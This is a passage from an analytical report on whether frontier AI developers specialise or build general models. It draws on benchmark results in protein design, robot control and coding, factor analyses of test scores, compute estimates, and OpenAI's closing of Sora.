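The 43.7% came from an unreleased research model, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. Memorised answers may have raised some of the scores, as oaoage notes. OpenAI had warned in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value. That page describes GPT-4b micro, the company's specialised protein model, and reports that such models also improve predictably with more parameters and data.

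Specialised models have kept a clear lead in predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, a task at which OpenAI's general models are weak. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold for this problem and trained it on structures determined by laboratory experiments. Specialised design tools are also still improving. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, and in October UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced a new open-source model that it said surpassed its predecessors.

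### Robot control

Controlling a robot tests whether skill with language and code carries over to physical movement. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave general models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

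| Model | Successful episodes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and taking a part from a conveyor and fitting it onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to a goal every time. Those four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 35% of the episodes on the other six tasks. All the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

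The successes mostly involved working out an answer and then making a few precise movements. The failures involved gripping awkward objects such as plates and cloth, a skill people learn largely by touch. The test included no model trained specially for robots, so it shows how far general models have come but not whether a specialist would beat them.

Some of what general models can do may also depend on specialised software. In separate experiments, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. General models also did best in protein design when they could use a specialised model for part of the work.

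General models can nevertheless beat older robot software. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot that had to pick out the right object. The model succeeded in 90% of attempts when it chose movements from camera images, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. The model cost about $5 per attempt and was so slow that Toropov had to adjust the setup for the delay. At that price, a million attempts would cost $5 million, which could pay for a lot of specialised training. A factory that repeats one movement all day therefore has a good reason to train a smaller controller, even if a general model can do the job.

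### Small models and private data

Small models are also cheaper for narrow office tasks. In the financial tests, a version of BERT trained to classify headlines scored 95 against GPT-4's 86, and the small model for finding names beat GPT-4 by 26 points. Kimi K3 uses about 300 times as many parameters on each token as BERT-Large, so a company that sorts millions of headlines would save most of its computing bill by using the smaller model.

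The small models did best where the right answer depends on rules particular to the task, such as which words count as part of a company's name. Models learn those rules better from labelled examples than from general knowledge. GPT-4 did better on tasks that needed broader understanding, such as answering questions about company reports. These results date from 2023, and newer general models may have narrowed the gap.

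Private data could give a specialist a more lasting advantage, but it can be less exclusive than it appears. Only 0.7% of BloombergGPT's training tokens came from Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis, while 42% came from web pages the company selected. A rival could have collected many of those pages, though it would have needed to repeat the selection.

Microsoft has data that is harder to copy. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the company built a security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, on decades of internal records and trillions of daily signals from its customers' devices, accounts and networks. The amount of data doesn't show how much it improves the model. To measure that, Microsoft would have to compare versions trained with and without the data, as Moonshot did.

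### Which fields reward specialised training

Specialised training helps most clearly in two cases. One is a narrow task that a company repeats many times under its own rules, where a small model can be cheaper and more accurate than a general one. The other is work with data that ordinary text describes poorly, such as protein structures or the feel of an object in a robot's hand. Pre-training on text helps a general model less with such data, and specialists can collect measurements that the general model lacks.

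Neither case gives a frontier developer much reason to drop other fields. A headline classifier costs a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs to train, and a general model can use a protein model or robot controller as a tool, so its developer does not need to repeat the specialised training.

Specialisation helps less in programming, mathematics and most financial analysis, because public text is plentiful, computers can check many of the answers, and models already learn much of what they need in pre-training. Field-specific training can still decide who leads, as Moonshot's hacking test suggests, but a large developer can add that training to a general model.

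Specialised models could be harder to match in law, insurance and parts of medicine, because much of the useful data is private and nobody can score the results quickly. A specialist with years of case records and expert reviewers might keep an advantage despite transfer. Experiments on transfer have so far mostly used problems with checkable answers, so they provide the least evidence about the fields where the case for specialising is strongest.

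## What AI developers have done so far

By late 2026 the leading developers were still training general models. There was little sign that their models were growing less alike or that each company was leaving some subjects to its rivals, as would happen if rising costs were pushing them into separate fields. However, OpenAI had given up a video product, partly to free compute, and several smaller companies had stopped training frontier models.

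### One general factor in the test scores

Tests for AI models range from physics questions to software repair, so a specialised model should do well on some and badly on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked for such patterns with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation among models:

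component = *w*₁ × score₁ + *w*₂ × score₂ + …

The squares of the weights must add up to 1. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component would account for all the variation if every test measured the same ability, while no component would account for much if the tests measured unrelated abilities.

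In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, so it is close to a simple average of the test scores. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with random data. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

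The analysis has two weaknesses. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. It also included only models with at least eight scores. Specialised models seldom have scores on that many general tests, and Epoch AI warns that a model that is very capable in its own field can score low on its capabilities index. The analysis therefore mostly describes developers that try to cover every field, and it could easily miss one that had narrowed its work to a single field.

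Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability governs success at apparently unrelated tasks, and a developer that raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and each must be developed separately, but customers want all of them and developers pay to develop them all. Test scores would look much the same in both cases.

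Specialising would save much more in the contingent case, however. Developers in that case build general models only because they can afford to, and much of the cost is specific to individual fields, whereas nearly all of it is shared across fields in the deep case.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though they might buy them even if the training transfers well to other work.

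### Whether later data change the picture

Comparing models from different years makes their relative strengths look more alike, because a recent model beats an old one at nearly everything. Epoch AI notes this problem in its comparison of 17 tests. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields, where 1 means two tests rank the models identically.

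Three analyses use other data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses scores collected by Artificial Analysis. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyses the models of each period separately, which reduces the problem of comparing old models with new ones. *CogBattery* (2026) gives models memory tests and other tasks like those psychologists give people.

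| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | those with eight or more scores | varied, created since 2023 | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, March 2023–March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April–September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, after September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
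| *CogBattery* | not given here | cognitive tasks | 39% |

Differences between studies mean little, because a few similar tests produce a stronger first factor than many varied ones. Krakauer's three rows use the same four tests and suggest that models began to diverge when reasoning models appeared, but the last row covers only four models. With four models and four tests, the first factor would typically account for half to two-thirds of the variation even if the scores were random, so that row's 64% is very weak evidence of anything.

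In *CogBattery*, models with more parameters tended to score higher on the first factor (the correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.80). Larger models did better across many tasks at once, which would be expected if a large share of the resources used in training benefited many tasks.

Claude's performance has become less uneven across fields. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared each Claude model's scores in software engineering and mathematics with its score on the general index. Nearly every generation scored higher in software engineering than on the general index. In mathematics, earlier models fell clearly short of their general scores, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point.

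*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fitted four skills instead of a single overall score and predicted held-out scores considerably better. The skills were solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, carrying out long tasks, and answering the questions in older tests. The data also included people, whose strengths differ greatly from those of models, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the fit needed extra assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on the one before it. The four skills are kinds of task, not industries, so a model with an uneven profile across them could still serve lawyers, doctors and programmers.

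### Guessing and coding in late 2026

Leading models now differ most clearly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions about law, health, software and other subjects, and calculates

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions left unanswered)

Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra in its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's models guess far less. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and some figures in the next table are calculated from the published ones using this formula.

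| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable 5.2 is worth 79 − 12*c* and Gemini 4 Carbon about 58 − 5*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 3, and Carbon is better above that. A hospital might prefer Carbon, while someone who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.2.

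The products differ in how cautious they are, but this isn't specialisation, because caution is useful in every field and a developer can change it without giving any field up. For example, Carbon's guessing rate falls from 11% to 4% when it runs at medium instead of high reasoning effort.

The leading developers are now nearly level in programming. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) scored coding agents, which are models combined with software that lets them edit and run code. Gemini 4 Neon scored 59, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 58. Neon cost $6.86 per task, Fable 5.2 cost $15.47 and Opus 5.5 cost $12.61. Three weeks earlier, Google's best score was three points behind Opus 5.5, and Artificial Analysis noted that Google had historically underperformed in this area.

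Some models hold smaller leads in other fields. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra led in building interactive 3D scenes and in agentic scientific research, and scored four points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of robot control. Gemini 4 Neon led in the presentation quality of office documents. None of these models is weak in the fields where a rival leads, so their developers do not appear to have sacrificed those fields to improve others.

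### Anthropic and the move beyond coding

Anthropic comes closest to the specialised developer that the cost argument describes. It concentrated on programming and sold mainly to businesses, and its early models had uneven abilities that fit this focus. It also had much less to spend than OpenAI, its main rival. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's cloud bill in 2024 and 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's.

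But Anthropic's models became broader as the company grew. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' general index. It also led in factual knowledge, on a difficult exam covering many subjects, and on the hardest questions in a test of physics reasoning. A tight budget may have influenced which field Anthropic worked on first, but the company used its later growth to improve in the others.

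Factors other than cost may also explain the early focus. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic deliberately gave Claude this focus, and demand also grew fastest in programming. Anthropic still sells Claude for a narrower range of uses than the model can handle, so by late 2026 its strategy looked more like product focus than model specialisation.

### OpenAI and the closing of Sora

OpenAI is the clearest case of a leading developer dropping a field because of compute. It launched an app for its video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, announced in March 2026 that the app would close, and shut it down on 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

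An OpenAI spokesperson linked the decision to shut down Sora to a narrower focus and growing demand for compute, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a significant amount of compute at a time when every frontier developer was short of processing power.

Sora was one of several cuts at OpenAI. The week before, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, had told staff that it was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and other productive uses (Axios, *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, 2026). OpenAI also stopped trying to handle shoppers' purchases itself and focused on helping them browse.

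These decisions support part of the cost argument. Much of a video generator's cost is specific to video, because it needs its own training and a lot of compute to serve. Dropping one therefore frees resources that dropping law or medicine from a language model would not. But OpenAI used the freed capacity for a general model. The company presents *GPT-6 Astra*, released that September, as a leader in software engineering, computer use, security, science and professional work.

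OpenAI's retreat from video may not be permanent either. The Sora research team kept working on simulating physical environments, which OpenAI said would help robotics. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI planned to bring the model back and that xAI and Google had kept working on video. If OpenAI closed Sora because it was short of compute, it could reopen it when it has more.

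In November OpenAI also disbanded its specialised robotics team, but it continued to work on robotics. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, explains that the researchers joined other teams because the company's general models had started to control robots. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) adds that they moved to divisions under Mark Chen and Greg Brockman.

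In biology, OpenAI also moved from a separate protein model, GPT-4b micro, to its general GPT-6 models. In coding, Epoch AI listed OpenAI's Codex series among the few prominent specialised models of 2025. A year later, Artificial Analysis ran the general GPT-6.2 Astra inside OpenAI's Codex software. OpenAI has reduced its number of products and separate teams, while its main model covers more fields than before.

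### Google and Meta

Google still works in all its main fields. Gemini 4 Neon accepts text, images, video and speech, and the company also develops video generators and a separate family of robot models. It sells these models through its consumer app, cloud business and programming tools.

According to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), which draws on other news reports, Google gave more researchers' time and compute to coding from the start of 2026. By April it had formed a special coding team, with direct involvement from its co-founder Sergey Brin and from Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's technology chief. Google moved these resources into a field where it was behind, whereas the cost argument implies that a developer would leave such a field to the leader.

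In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Kavukcuoglu promotes the model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost, but it remains general-purpose.

Meta can offer an AI agent to the users of its social networks, which gives it a large market of its own. This focus is at the product level, because the underlying Muse models are general. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rated Muse Wonder at 1659 in a test of long office tasks, ahead of Grok 4.7 at 1638 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 1609. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1678, higher than all three.

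Meta has also moved towards the frontier as costs have risen. By outside estimates, Meta split its AI computing in mid-2025 about equally between frontier models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. According to Epoch AI, the company gave frontier AI a much higher priority late that year, offered top researchers very high pay, and began renting capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave to add to its own. Advertising income pays for much of this.

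### SpaceXAI as a supplier of compute

SpaceXAI responded to the high price of compute by renting some of its own to other developers. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has roughly half the computing power that SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that Google also rents capacity from SpaceXAI.

The maximum of $15 billion a year from Anthropic would pay for 30 training runs like Grok 4's, though SpaceXAI also has to pay for the data centres. At the same time, SpaceXAI was expanding Colossus 2 to more than twice the computing power the company had used in total at the end of 2025. It could therefore supply its rivals and still have more compute for its own models than before, depending on how much of the new site it rents out.

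SpaceXAI has not specialised its model, and Grok 4.7 is rated close to the leading models in office work. Its business has become broader, since it now sells both models and the computing power to train them. However, its deal with Anthropic suggests that the chips were worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceXAI. If that remained true for several years, SpaceXAI might find it more profitable to stop developing frontier models and rent out its chips instead.

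### How many developers remain at the frontier

The number of developers at the frontier depends on where one draws the line. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after March 2023, so the frontier arguably consisted of one company then. According to Epoch AI, no later model has led for much more than three months. By November 2024, 16 developers had beaten the original GPT-4, but that fixed standard gets cheaper to reach every year. In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places on Artificial Analysis' general index.

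Measuring by compute gives a slightly larger group. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows each central estimate as a share of the world's working AI chips, which Epoch AI puts at 16 million H100 equivalents, assuming new chips take three months to install.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of world total |
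|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

If chips take six months to install, the world total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together used over half of the group's compute, but the intervals around their estimates overlap so much that either could have used the most.

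The rest of the world's chips ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other services. Epoch AI lacked good estimates for Microsoft's and Amazon's own models, and either could belong on the list. Amazon has since released its Ergo model, so the number of wealthy companies training general models may still be rising.

Chinese developers' models are close to American ones in quality, but the companies earn much less from AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025, and that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

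The number of frontier developers may fall as OpenAI and Anthropic grow. Both companies' compute grew faster than the world's total in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the market to consolidate around them. So far the pattern resembles what Sutton called escalation, and there is no sign that frontier developers are specialising in separate fields.

### Companies that left or stayed out

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI moved away from training their own frontier models after 2024 deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively. Inflection turned to adapting AI for business customers, and Character.AI said it would use other companies' models more.

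Adept came closest to citing cost as its reason for changing its plan. It said that continuing with the original plan would have meant devoting a great deal of attention to raising money for its own general models. Although Adept had chosen to focus on a single field early on, it still had to pay for a general model to build on.

Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada have survived without matching the leaders' spending, and neither is among Epoch AI's five large users of compute. Both rely mainly on focused products. Mistral publishes general open-weight models and since 2024 has added smaller ones for particular jobs such as programming. Cohere sells language models to businesses and governments, many of which want to run them on their own machines.

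Newer laboratories have chosen a single field from the start. Periodic Labs, which works on materials science, raised $300 million in 2025, less than the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Physical Intelligence, founded in 2024 to develop robot control, built its first model on top of a small open-weight model from Google. These companies train specialised models and show that a specialist can raise money and start work. But they never had a frontier general model to narrow, so they provide little evidence of what a leading developer would do if its money ran short.

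Other companies specialise without training a large model. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has assembled 120 private legal tasks in 24 practice areas. Artificial Analysis uses these tasks to test general models. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, a programming service, divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to Artificial Analysis, it scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 at half the cost per task. A customer that can combine two general models this cheaply has less need for a specialised one.

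The companies that have specialised are therefore mostly those that rent or adapt someone else's model, which spares them most of the cost of training one.

### Why they all pursue coding

OpenAI and Google both responded to Anthropic's early lead in programming by putting more into coding. Ilya Sutskever predicted the opposite, that a company would see a rival's lead in one line of work and choose another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes those models for coding and professional work, much as Google promotes Gemini 4 Neon.

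Epoch AI found that demand for coding and for agents that carry out long tasks grew especially fast in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year, which suggests the market has room for several companies.

Developers also use these models themselves. Fortune reports that Brin told Google's staff that better coding models were a step towards AI that improves itself, and urged DeepMind to make its models the "primary developers" of code. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month.

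The gain was still moderate in early 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Research also includes other work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish. If engineering takes half of a project's time and the rest is no faster, the whole project speeds up by

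1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.6) = 1.23 times

Even so, a developer that works 23% faster can improve its model in every field. The cost of a good coding model is therefore partly shared across fields, even though the model is trained for only one. A company could use a rival's coding model instead, but the rival would set the price and could withdraw access.

Programming speeds up AI research more directly than any other commercial field does. A developer short of compute therefore has more reason to give up video than programming, and OpenAI made that choice in March 2026.
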